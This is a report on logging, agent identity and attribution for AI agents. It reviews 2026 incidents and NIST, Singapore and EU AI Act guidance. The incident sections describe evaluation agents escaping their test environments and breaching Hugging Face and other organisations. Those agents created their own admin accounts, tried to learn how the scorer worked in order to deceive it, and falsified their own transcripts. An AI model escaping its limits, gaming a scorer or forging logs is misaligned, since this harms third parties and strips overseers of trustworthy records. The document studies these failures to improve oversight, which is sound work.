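No major developer publishes results for all of these tests, and the published results give reason for caution, especially with the newest models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially less useful to monitors than that of its earlier models. Astra can also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what its reasoning contains. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, though still legible. Anthropic's tests consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in the company's more powerful models. Most of these tests are the developers' own, and they differ too much to compare companies fairly.

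Davies and Bearman acknowledge that a model's greater control over its reasoning text doesn't prove that it uses the text to deceive. They still consider the text one of the most valuable means of monitoring advanced AI. Monitoring can be useful if it catches most harmful plans, but an investigation needs stronger proof because the investigator has to know whether the explanation for a particular refund is true.

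A reader can also misjudge the text. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked a jury of three OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1, to assess other models' analyses of possible security flaws. The jury received the code, the model's reasoning and answer, and the correct answer. For one of the assessed models, the jury agreed with human experts in 42 per cent of cases, but it would have agreed in 53 per cent if it had called every analysis correct. Across three models, it recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. Newer models might do better, but the result is a good reason not to let a language model alone decide what P intended.

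Often, as with Codex, the shop can read only a summary of the reasoning. Li and colleagues warn that a summary may leave out a model's doubts and changes of mind, or make its reasoning seem more coherent than it was. The shop should record whether it stored the original text or a summary, and keep that text separate from Alice's request and P's tool call. If P wrote that the order notes called for 400 euros, the investigator would know to examine the notes first. If P didn't mention the notes, they could still be the cause, so the investigator would have to check every document in the prompt.

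## Did logs and identities show who did what in the incidents of 2026?

The shop and the payment company can compare their logs because each knows that the other is involved. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents left their permitted scope and entered the systems of organisations that had no idea whose agents they were. The companies running the agents didn't know about the intrusions either, although they had the logs. It took them between nine days and several months to make the connection:

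| Incident | Agents' access | Operator made the connection | Who learned of it, and when | Delay from access to connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | OpenAI, 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | 9 days |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, August | Australian government, 10 September | 6 to 11 weeks |
| Three organisations entered by Claude models | April to July | Anthropic, late July | The public on 30 July | About 3 to 4 months for the earliest |

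### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, detected the attack with software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. The company used language models to reconstruct the timeline from this log in hours instead of days, identify the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Commercial models refused to analyse the log because it was full of attack commands, so the company ran an openly available model on its own computers.

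Hugging Face could tell that the attacker was an autonomous agent system, but not which model it used or who was running it. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement as the work of an unknown party. The credentials in its records didn't identify the attacker, because the agents had used Hugging Face users' login tokens that they found exposed on the internet. The platform had authenticated the tokens correctly, but their owners had nothing to do with the attack.

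### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

On 17 July, OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked the company whether the attack had affected any OpenAI data. Two days later, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity on its own research systems. It traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit security flaws, and began stopping the test runs.

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, OpenAI staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July so that it could cancel the credentials, and learned that it had already replaced two of them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that this was when OpenAI realised it was looking at the same incident as Hugging Face. Hugging Face had also found the same outside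 account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

The attribution therefore rested on three details that appeared in both companies' evidence, none of which was an agent identifier. It also depended on luck, because OpenAI began investigating after agents triggered an alert by attacking OpenAI's own systems, separately from the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had not attacked those systems, OpenAI might have taken much longer to investigate.

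OpenAI could probably have made the connection on 17 July by searching its agents' logs for Hugging Face's web addresses. It later used a similar search to select transcripts for outside investigators. The search would also have returned harmless runs, since agents have many legitimate reasons to visit Hugging Face, but it might have saved three days. Those days mattered because agents gained further access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

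Signed web requests would not have sped this up much, because these agents used other people's credentials and had bypassed the authorised route out of OpenAI's network.

### Earlier warnings

OpenAI had recorded signs of trouble weeks before the attack:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unofficial message board and reaching the internet without permission. Agents had set up the board on an internal server that supplied them with software packages.
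- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and noted the message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after the package server had failed, staff discovered that someone had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline and replaced it, but the people in charge of incident response didn't realise how significant the message board was. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

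Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The June alert is the clearest example. Staff had attributed the activity to the right test two weeks before the attack, so they needed a rule for when to stop a test, and a more detailed log would have added little.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It also says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the system after it knew what to look for, and the alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

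Many research agents at OpenAI shared one credential for the package server, which made the investigation harder. OpenAI stopped giving that credential to new agents after the failure in early July. A separate credential for each agent would have helped, but would not have fully solved the problem, because agents with administrator access could create their own accounts. On 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

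### What outside investigators could reconstruct

OpenAI invited three outsiders to study how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's report. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and the records they received grew each time:

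| Visit | Agent transcripts | Entries from the message board | Share of relevant activity in the transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | Unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | Roughly 30%, as OpenAI later calculated |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | Just over 90% |

The 1.2 million entries contained over 70,000 messages and files, many of which the agents had split into pieces. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

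The investigators also used the message board to test whether the transcripts were complete. They drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the final set of transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for another six. An earlier test had used a smaller set of transcripts, which covered less than a third of the activity, and had identified who wrote only three out of 15 messages about the attack. Without a second record to compare, the investigators might have thought the smaller set was nearly complete.

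Individual agents were harder to identify because they had chosen their own names on the board. The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, and a later agent with the same task used a similar name. The investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project until their third visit. An official instance number on every message and transcript would have prevented the confusion.

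The transcripts also lacked the times of individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't restore them in the time available, so the investigators estimated them. They looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by running a command that displays the date, and spaced the other actions between those points. To check the method, they hid about 139,000 known times and estimated each from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. A timestamp on every tool call, which ordinary tracing software records, would have made this work unnecessary.

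Some gaps remained:

- The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July and no message-board dump from that period. They report that replacing the package server erased the earlier messages, while OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage.
- Many agents stopped at the same time, at about 01:30 on 12 July. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but don't know why.
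- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access again. The investigators saw no successful edits to the board but couldn't rule them out.

The two reports also disagree about the motive. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it, since many of them already believed their tasks were impossible. This explanation has better support, because the investigators traced the attack back through the agents' messages and reasoning. Hugging Face's records alone would have suggested OpenAI's explanation. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test's challenges and solutions, according to an account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging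 Face* (Schneier, 2026).

Knowing whose agents were responsible didn't settle who was liable. Schneier asks why the authorities aren't charging OpenAI under the US law against computer fraud. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive saying he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and reports that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

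### The limits of the investigators' access

The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems or run the research model behind most of the attack. They had to ask OpenAI for records, and the company provided more several times. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report and allowed them to quote only 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. They say the company removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

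They also agreed in advance to seven questions, which left out whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how training had produced the behaviour. They acknowledge that, in some drafting decisions, they took into account the risk that a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators. This is a reason not to treat the report as a full audit, though it doesn't undermine their figures. METR wants outside investigations to cover root causes as well, which The Decoder says could take weeks or months.

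### False entries in the transcripts

The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved the task. Many therefore tried to alter the transcripts, and some succeeded. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, contained a false record of one or more tool calls. One transcript showed a harmless command with an output that the command couldn't have produced.

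OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the false entries the investigators found, unless those logs were separate from the transcripts the investigators received. The investigators' account is more convincing because they counted the cases and described individual examples. All the false entries they found were small tests and easy to recognise. Many agents tried to alter earlier entries, but the investigators found none that succeeded.

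A hash chain wouldn't have exposed these entries. But preparing the deception left traces in the transcript, so a reader could tell at what point to start relying on an outside record instead.

The true number of altered transcripts is probably higher than 96. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to search the material, and it missed at least one altered transcript that they already knew about. An earlier search for deception had detected none of the false tool calls. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They noticed no lies, but found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. A model from another company would have been safer to use, though not necessarily more accurate.

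### Six runs out of 141,006

Anthropic's agents had entered other organisations' systems as early as April, but the evidence remained in the company's logs until late July, when OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (OECD, 2026), an AI-generated summary on the intergovernmental organisation's incident monitor, dates the incidents to between April and July and attributes them to misconfigured test environments.

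According to Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, the company examined 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found that six were affected. Someone who read 1,000 of the transcripts at random would have had a 4 per cent chance of seeing an affected run. Searching all of them took at most nine days.

Anthropic was able to identify the models from the transcripts once it searched them. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) names them as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research prototype, and reports that they behaved differently when they encountered evidence that their targets were real. Better records would have done little to shorten the delay in finding the intrusions, but Anthropic could have found the first one by May if it had run the same search every month.

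A visible identity might also have helped, but only if the organisations had been paying attention. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, two of the three hadn't noticed the intrusions. A label with Anthropic's name and a contact address could have helped the third find the source sooner.

The operator of the test environment would be better placed to add such a label than the agent. These tests were supposed to run in isolation, so any traffic that left the environment was a mistake, and labelling it wouldn't have affected a test that worked properly. But the environments belonged to other companies, which would have had to agree to this.

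### The Medicare portal

Agents accessed the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI knew about it in August, and the Australian government received a report on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

At least ten days of that delay, and possibly 40, came after OpenAI knew about the access. Better logs or a faster search couldn't have shortened that part, which depended on how quickly OpenAI decided to tell the government. Faster review could have shortened the earlier part, since at least six weeks passed between the access and OpenAI's discovery of it.

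The Medicare case is the strongest argument for a visible agent identity. If the portal's log had contained a verified link to OpenAI and the operator had recognised the access as improper, it could have contacted the company in June without waiting for a report. An early warning would also have given the operator a better chance to save its own logs, which an organisation may have deleted by the time it learns of an intrusion 84 days later.

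### UK AISI's 122 runs

UK AISI found 19 unsanctioned internet actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described incidents involving UK AISI as separate from the Hugging Face attack.

About 8 per cent of UK AISI's runs were affected, compared with about 0.004 per cent of Anthropic's. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the runs came from different tests, and UK AISI counted unsanctioned actions on the internet while Anthropic was looking for unauthorised access to real organisations, which is much rarer. To allow a comparison, both evaluators would have to publish the same counts: runs with any unsanctioned connection, runs that reached a real organisation, and runs that gained access to its systems.

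UK AISI's records were detailed enough to count individual actions, so an automatic alert at the first unsanctioned connection would have helped more than extra detail. An alert could have let staff stop each run before the agent took a second action, which would have prevented up to nine of the 19 actions in the 10 runs. A visible identity would mainly have helped the owners of the sites the agents contacted, who could have asked UK AISI what its agents were doing.

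## What are national standards institutes doing?

Evaluators can publish comparable counts of unsanctioned actions only if they agree on what to count. Similarly, the shop's and the payment company's records of a refund are much easier to compare if both follow the same guidance. National standards institutes write such guidance and bring together the organisations that would use it. In the United States, NIST started several projects on agent identity, logging and incidents in 2026, and most were unfinished at the end of November.

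### Guidance without the power to compel

An institute such as NIST can publish voluntary guidance, build working examples in a laboratory, hold workshops and take proposals to international bodies. It can't make the shop give P a separate identity, or fine the shop for keeping poor logs. Booth and colleagues write in NIST's concept paper that organisations are responsible for assessing their own risks before they adopt a recommendation.

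Voluntary guidance can still become a requirement. The law firm Pillsbury expects that NIST's work on agents may influence procurement rules and supervisors' decisions. If a bank wrote the guidance into its contracts, a payment company would have to follow it to keep the bank as a partner, and might then require the same of shops. NIST's drafts also influence work abroad. For example, the international network of AI measurement bodies drew partly on NIST AI 800-2 for its advice about benchmark tests.

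The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees US federal agencies for the president, can give them orders. According to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026), a new OMB memo requires agencies to keep their security logs searchable for six months and to synchronise the timestamps. Outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to estimate when agents acted, so the timestamp rule is useful. But agencies don't always carry out OMB's orders on time, and 20 of 23 missed the August 2023 deadline for reaching maturity level 3 under its previous logging memo. They blamed a lack of staff and technical difficulties, among other things, and voluntary guidance doesn't remove either obstacle.

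### NIST's projects in 2026

Two parts of NIST do most of this work. CAISI, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, tests models and is industry's main government contact for such testing. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example systems from commercial products and documents how it built them.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| January | CAISI asks for information on securing AI agents, with answers due by 9 March |
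| 5 February | NCCoE publishes its concept paper on agent identity, with comments due by 2 April |
| 17 February | NIST launches the AI Agent Standards Initiative |
| 14 May | NIST holds a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants |
| 16 October | NIST and two security agencies publish ten practices for incidents in training and testing |
| 27 October | NIST publishes ten tenets for agent identity systems |
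| By 17 November | NCCoE has released a summary of the comments on its concept paper |

The January request and the February concept paper serve different purposes, so a company that wanted to influence both had to respond to each. ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes the request as a search for ways to measure and improve the security of agents, both in development and in use. In the concept paper, NCCoE asks which identity standards it should demonstrate in its laboratory.

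The AI Agent Standards Initiative is the broader programme. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists its three pillars:

- Industry-led standards for agents, and US leadership in international standards bodies.
- Open-source protocols for agents, which a community of developers would write and maintain.
- Research on the security and identity of agents.

FDD's *Eyeing China's Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026), a think tank policy brief, interprets the initiative as an attempt to put agents at the centre of American technological dominance. The first pillar supports that reading, although none of the three pillars mentions China. The second pillar is probably more important for logging, because tools such as the payment server use open protocols, and a field for the agent's identity helps little unless those protocols carry it.

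NIST now uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI, following a September 2026 executive order to federal agencies. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and NCCoE's project now refers to "SI agents". The concept paper keeps its old title, so a search for either term alone will miss some of the project's documents.

### The concept paper's five areas

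Booth and colleagues describe five areas that the identity project could explore. Each corresponds to something an investigator would want to know about the refund:

| Area | What NCCoE would explore | What it could establish about the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | How access systems can distinguish agents from people | P made the request, not Alice |
| Authorisation | How to grant rights to an agent and enforce them | P had permission to issue refunds |
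| Access delegation | How to link an agent to a specific user | P was acting for Alice |
| Logging and transparency | How to link actions to an agent and make their results visible | P requested 40 euros and the payment server accepted |
| Tracking data flows | How to record the sources of prompts and other input | The figure came from Alice, not from the notes on the order |

The paper's two questions about auditing are the hardest to answer. The first is how to keep a "tamper-proof and verifiable" record of an agent's actions and intent, which hash chains and reasoning text can't fully provide. The second is how to ensure non-repudiation and tie each action back to a person's authorisation. Existing tokens can do much of this if the shop's login server identifies both Alice and P in them, but they can't show that Alice understood what she was authorising.

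Most of the standards under consideration, including OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM, came up in the refund token example. Another candidate is Next Generation Access Control, which represents users, data and policies as a single graph and can change permissions in response to events. The shop could use it to suspend P's right to issue refunds after P had refunded the same order twice. The log would then have to record the suspension, or an investigator couldn't tell why the payment server refused a third request.

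The project covers only agents inside organisations, where the operator controls both the agent and the systems it uses. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources for later, so the first results won't help the courier decide whether to trust P. The project also excludes systems that only retrieve documents to improve a model's answers.

They suggest demonstrating agents that help staff with everyday tasks, agents that analyse security data, and agents that write and release software. None of these agents has to move money or deal with another company's customers. A demonstration based on the refund would be a tougher test of non-repudiation, because the shop and the payment company would each have a reason to blame the other.

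### What the public comments disagreed about

The concept paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk by one of the paper's authors. Many organisations evidently care about the subject, but they want different things from NIST. Some commenters also sell identity products and would benefit if NIST recommended their approach.

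One basic disagreement is over whether agents need a new kind of identity. Aegis Labs (2026), a small group with its own specification to promote, argues that existing systems for people and service accounts don't extend cleanly to agents. It wants a third class of actor with a separate model of authorisation. NIST holds that agent identity can build on existing standards. The refund token mostly supports NIST's position. It doesn't mark P as an AI agent, which is a real gap, but an extra field would fix that more easily than a new system.

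The OpenID Foundation, in its response to CAISI's request, was more concerned about organisations ignoring existing standards. Its members reported that private equity firms had let AI assistants sign in to document and email systems with employees' credentials. If one of those assistants leaked the terms of a deal, the audit log would show an employee's name. Adding a new class of actor to the standards wouldn't help a firm that shares passwords for convenience.

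Spruce Systems (2026), the company behind SpruceID, proposes giving an identity and a set of permissions to the environment an agent runs in, much as a computer system allots storage or network access. The agent would then need fewer separate OAuth approvals. The proposal works for attribution only if the shop runs R and P in separate environments, because in a shared environment both would present the same identity to the payment server.

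SpruceID also describes what an agent should do when it lacks a permission. If agent P could refund up to 100 euros and a customer was owed 150, P would send a request to a person or an authorised agent. SpruceID wants such requests to make sense to someone who hasn't seen the rest of the job. A self-explanatory request would help an auditor a year later as much as the person approving the refund.

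1Password, which sells password management software, calls for authentication and authorisation that adapt in real time to changes in an agent's behaviour. For example, the shop could cut P's limit to 10 euros after a burst of unusual refunds. This could prevent losses, but it makes the log harder to interpret because an investigator would need to know P's limit at the moment of each refund and which behaviour triggered the change.

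The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) argues that an agent's identity is incomplete without evidence of how safely the agent behaves. Under its proposal, agents would need a safety certificate before they could act in sensitive settings, and insurers could use the certificates to set premiums. But a certificate is only as reliable as the test behind it, and researchers found faults in half of the tasks on one widely used customer service benchmark. A model update could also make a certificate out of date, so the shop would do better to log the certificate with its date and the version of P it covers than to make it part of P's identity.

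The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit, asked CAISI to consider societal resilience and human control over agents, as well as technical security. Those aims go far beyond what an identity system can achieve, but nobody can be held to account without a record of who authorised an agent.

Commenters also wanted different levels of detail. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy recommends technology-neutral guidance that NIST updates often, because agents change faster than most standards do. NCCoE, however, plans to build with specific commercial products. Neutral guidance lasts longer, but an organization with no security specialist would probably learn more from a worked example, even one that goes out of date in two years.

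### The resource hub and the ten tenets

On 17 November, more than seven months after the original comment deadline, NCCoE still listed its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* project as "Soliciting Comments". By then it had opened an online resource hub and posted a summary of the comments there. It has replaced the fixed comment period with a rolling one, releasing material and reviewing feedback as it arrives. This lets NIST respond faster, but later versions may give different advice, so a company that follows the material should note the date of the version it used.

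The comments also shaped the ten tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the main ones. Each agent should have its own accountable identity, which others can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a person should step in when the stakes rise. The rules on permissions should be independent of the model's decisions about what to attempt. The log of an agent's actions should be tamper-evident and out of the agent's reach.

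"Tamper-evident" is a more realistic aim than the concept paper's "tamper-proof". Biometric Update's summary also mentions only a record of actions, not the record of intent that the concept paper asked about. If the practice guide takes the same approach, it will require something the shop can provide.

The tenets are meant to work together. One threat they address is the "confused deputy", a program with legitimate powers that someone else tricks into misusing them. P would be a confused deputy if a customer's hidden note led it to refund 400 euros. According to Biometric Update, the defence combines delegation, least privilege, policy separation and deterministic access decisions. For the refund, Alice's token could cover only 40 euros on order 1042, and a fixed rule outside the model could reject any larger request. The log would then contain a refused request for 400 euros, which is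 useful evidence of an attack.

The tenets cover both consumer and enterprise uses, and NCCoE plans to demonstrate both. This scope is broader than the concept paper's initial one, though it doesn't necessarily include agents from untrusted operators. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. The final product will be a practice guide with architectures, build details and lessons from the laboratory. Until the guide is published, the shop can use the tenets as goals for its identity system, but they don't explain how to configure one.

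### Security-control overlays

NIST could also set more specific requirements through overlays to SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. The catalogue covers what organisations should protect and record in any computer system. An overlay selects the controls relevant to a particular kind of system and explains how to apply them. In August 2025, NIST proposed a set of overlays for AI, including one for single agents and another for systems of several agents.

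The catalogue already covers much of what is needed to log the refund. Its control on the content of audit records requires the type of event, its time, place, source and outcome, and the identity of anyone or anything associated with it. Another control covers non-repudiation, including for a process that acts on a person's behalf. These controls are general, so the shop could name P in its log, omit R and Alice, and believe that it had complied. An overlay for multi-agent systems could prevent this by requiring logs to record the whole chain of delegation.

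Overlays may also have more force than the tenets. SP 800-53 is voluntary for companies, but US federal agencies have to apply its controls, and many pass the requirements on to their contractors. A logging requirement in an overlay could therefore reach agent developers through government contracts.

### Guidance on incidents

NIST had evidence of a gap in monitoring before the summer's intrusions. In March, NIST (2026) reported that participants in three workshops on monitoring AI systems after their release had repeatedly asked for more guidance on methods, including incident monitoring. Participants in the May workshop, which dealt directly with incidents, wanted common formats for incident reports and better preservation of evidence, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Preserving evidence is especially important because incidents involving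 AI are hard to reproduce.

They also recommended "reasoning-layer telemetry", which would record activity inside an agent that ordinary network monitoring misses. This could show a prompt injection taking effect, if the agent's written reasoning accurately reflects its actual reasoning.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its guidance on incident response. One part would deal with cyberattacks on AI systems, and a possible second part with misuse and malfunctions. NIST has so far committed only to examining whether to revise SP 800-92, its guide to managing logs, to cover telemetry, provenance and forensic evidence from AI. Of NIST's plans, this revision could be the most useful for logging, because security teams could apply the same guide to agents and ordinary software.

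The October practices are already available. NIST wrote them with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, mainly for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little supervision. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists five phases: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. Several of the recommendations address failures like those at OpenAI in July:

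- Operators should monitor the model, its harness, the host machine and the network, and keep the monitoring tools and logs out of the agent's reach, as Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* explains. Some of the agents at OpenAI had managed to falsify their own transcripts.
- Operators should use several models as monitors, ideally from different families. The outside investigators at OpenAI had relied on a model that was itself involved in the attack.
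- Agents should reach the network only through a monitored gateway with a list of permitted destinations, which can also supply a second log.

The practices also define a new kind of event, the "SI control incident". According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, one occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies or controls. An action counts as instructed if an attacker prompted it. If P broke the shop's rules by refunding 400 euros, that could be a control incident if P acted on its own initiative, but not if it followed a hidden note from the customer. An operator can't classify the refund without knowing where the 400-euro figure came from, so even counting incidents requires provenance records.

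*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) objects that the practices omit logs from identity systems and do too little for outsiders harmed by agents. Parnes is an executive at a security company and has a commercial interest in the subject, but the Hugging Face attack supports the criticism, because agents that use stolen login tokens leave much of their trail in identity logs. The practices do recommend that operators set up a channel for outside reports, but a victim can use it only after working out whose agent was responsible, which Hugging Face couldn't do in July.

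### The United Kingdom and Singapore

UK AISI, which has no regulatory powers either, influences logging mainly through software. An evaluator who runs a test in Inspect gets a detailed log without reading any guidance. Software can spread good logging practices faster than a document can, but its users also inherit its defaults, and Inspect by default discards most raw exchanges with the model provider. Inspect also doesn't cover the identity of deployed agents, which is left to other systems.

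Singapore has concentrated on how organisations manage their agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. The US practices that National Law Review calls the first government effort of this kind came nine months later. The framework's recommendations are to limit an agent's risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly.

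The framework recommends that each agent have a unique identity and that organisations record delegations of authority. It also advises that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have. If Alice may refund at most 100 euros, P couldn't use her authority to refund 400. The framework leaves the choice of token and log format to the organisation, so the shop would still need to choose technical standards to carry out the advice, and the payment company might choose different ones.

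## What do laws and formal standards require to be logged?

The EU AI Act is the main law that requires logging for AI systems, but only for those it classes as high-risk. That class would include an agent that screens job applicants, but almost certainly not Agent P's refund. Unlike the guidance from NIST and Singapore, the Act carries penalties. A company that breaks the rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, with the higher limit applying to large firms.

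### The Act's logging articles

The Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. A shop that builds P for itself is both. If the shop instead rents P from a software company, the software company is the provider and the shop is the deployer.

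Article 12 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they record events automatically throughout their lifetime. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from a German engineering association, lists three purposes for these records:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or may have changed substantially
- helping the provider monitor the system after its release
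- helping the deployer monitor the system in use

Two providers of similar systems may therefore log different events, as long as each log serves these purposes. None of the three purposes is to prove who authorised an action, so a log could serve them all and still omit the chain of delegation from Alice through R to P.

Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change the period. Both articles cover only the logs under a company's own control, so if the software company hosts P and stores all its logs, the shop may have nothing to keep. The Act also requires the provider's instructions to explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs, and a shop should read that explanation before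 it signs a contract.

Six months is longer than the longest delay in the 2026 incidents, which was about four months. But the Act generally exempts testing before a system goes on the market, unless the test takes place in real-world conditions. So Article 12 probably would not have applied to the test runs behind the Hugging Face attack, even if it had been in force.

### The list for biometric identification

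The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people from a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera with a database. According to VDE, the log of such a system must contain at least:

- the start and end time of each use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

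If the police stop the wrong person, an investigator can use these records to find the image, the database and the officers who confirmed the match. They are less useful for finding missed matches. The system doesn't have to keep images that matched nobody, and keeping them would mean storing the faces of everyone who walked past.

This is also the only part of Article 12 that requires the log to identify individuals, specifically the people who checked the system's output. For P's refund, that would be an approver rather than Alice, who asked for it.

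### When the rules apply

The logging rules were originally due to start applying in August 2026. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that took effect in July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one of the reasons. There are now two dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Rules apply from |
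|---|---|---|
| Systems for a sensitive use listed in Annex III | Screening job applicants, scoring creditworthiness | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that are part of a regulated product, or are one themselves (Annex I) | Medical devices, lifts | 2 August 2028 |

Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that a system already in service on the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although the rule for public authorities is less clear. A company could therefore release an agent in November 2027 and run it for years without the required logs. This would be hard to keep up for most agents, because their developers often replace the model or add tools, and those changes could count as significant. The company would also need good version records to show that none of them did.

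### How a standard gives a presumption of conformity

Article 12 is too general for an engineer to build from. The EU's usual solution is a harmonised standard, a technical document that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A provider that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The provider can use another method, but must then show that it satisfies the law.

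A published standard creates the presumption only after two further steps, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission reviews the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

In May 2023, the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for the AI Act. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2025, they adopted what *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures, including having a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. They aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026.

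Only one standard, EN 18286 on quality management, had reached that stage by late October 2026. The law firm Arthur Cox's newsletter, *Horizon Scanner* (2026), notes that the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17. A provider that follows EN 18286 can therefore claim the presumption for its quality management but not for its logs.

### Two logging standards

Two documents will cover logging in AI systems: the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 and the European draft prEN 18229-1, which connects logging to the AI Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) traces this arrangement to the Vienna Agreement of 1991, under which the international body ISO and the European body CEN avoid writing the same standard twice. ISO supplies the technical specification, and CEN relates it to European law.

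| | ISO/IEC 24970 | prEN 18229-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | When to log, what to record, how to store it | How to choose events and retention periods that satisfy the Act |
| Written for | AI systems anywhere | Mainly organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service |
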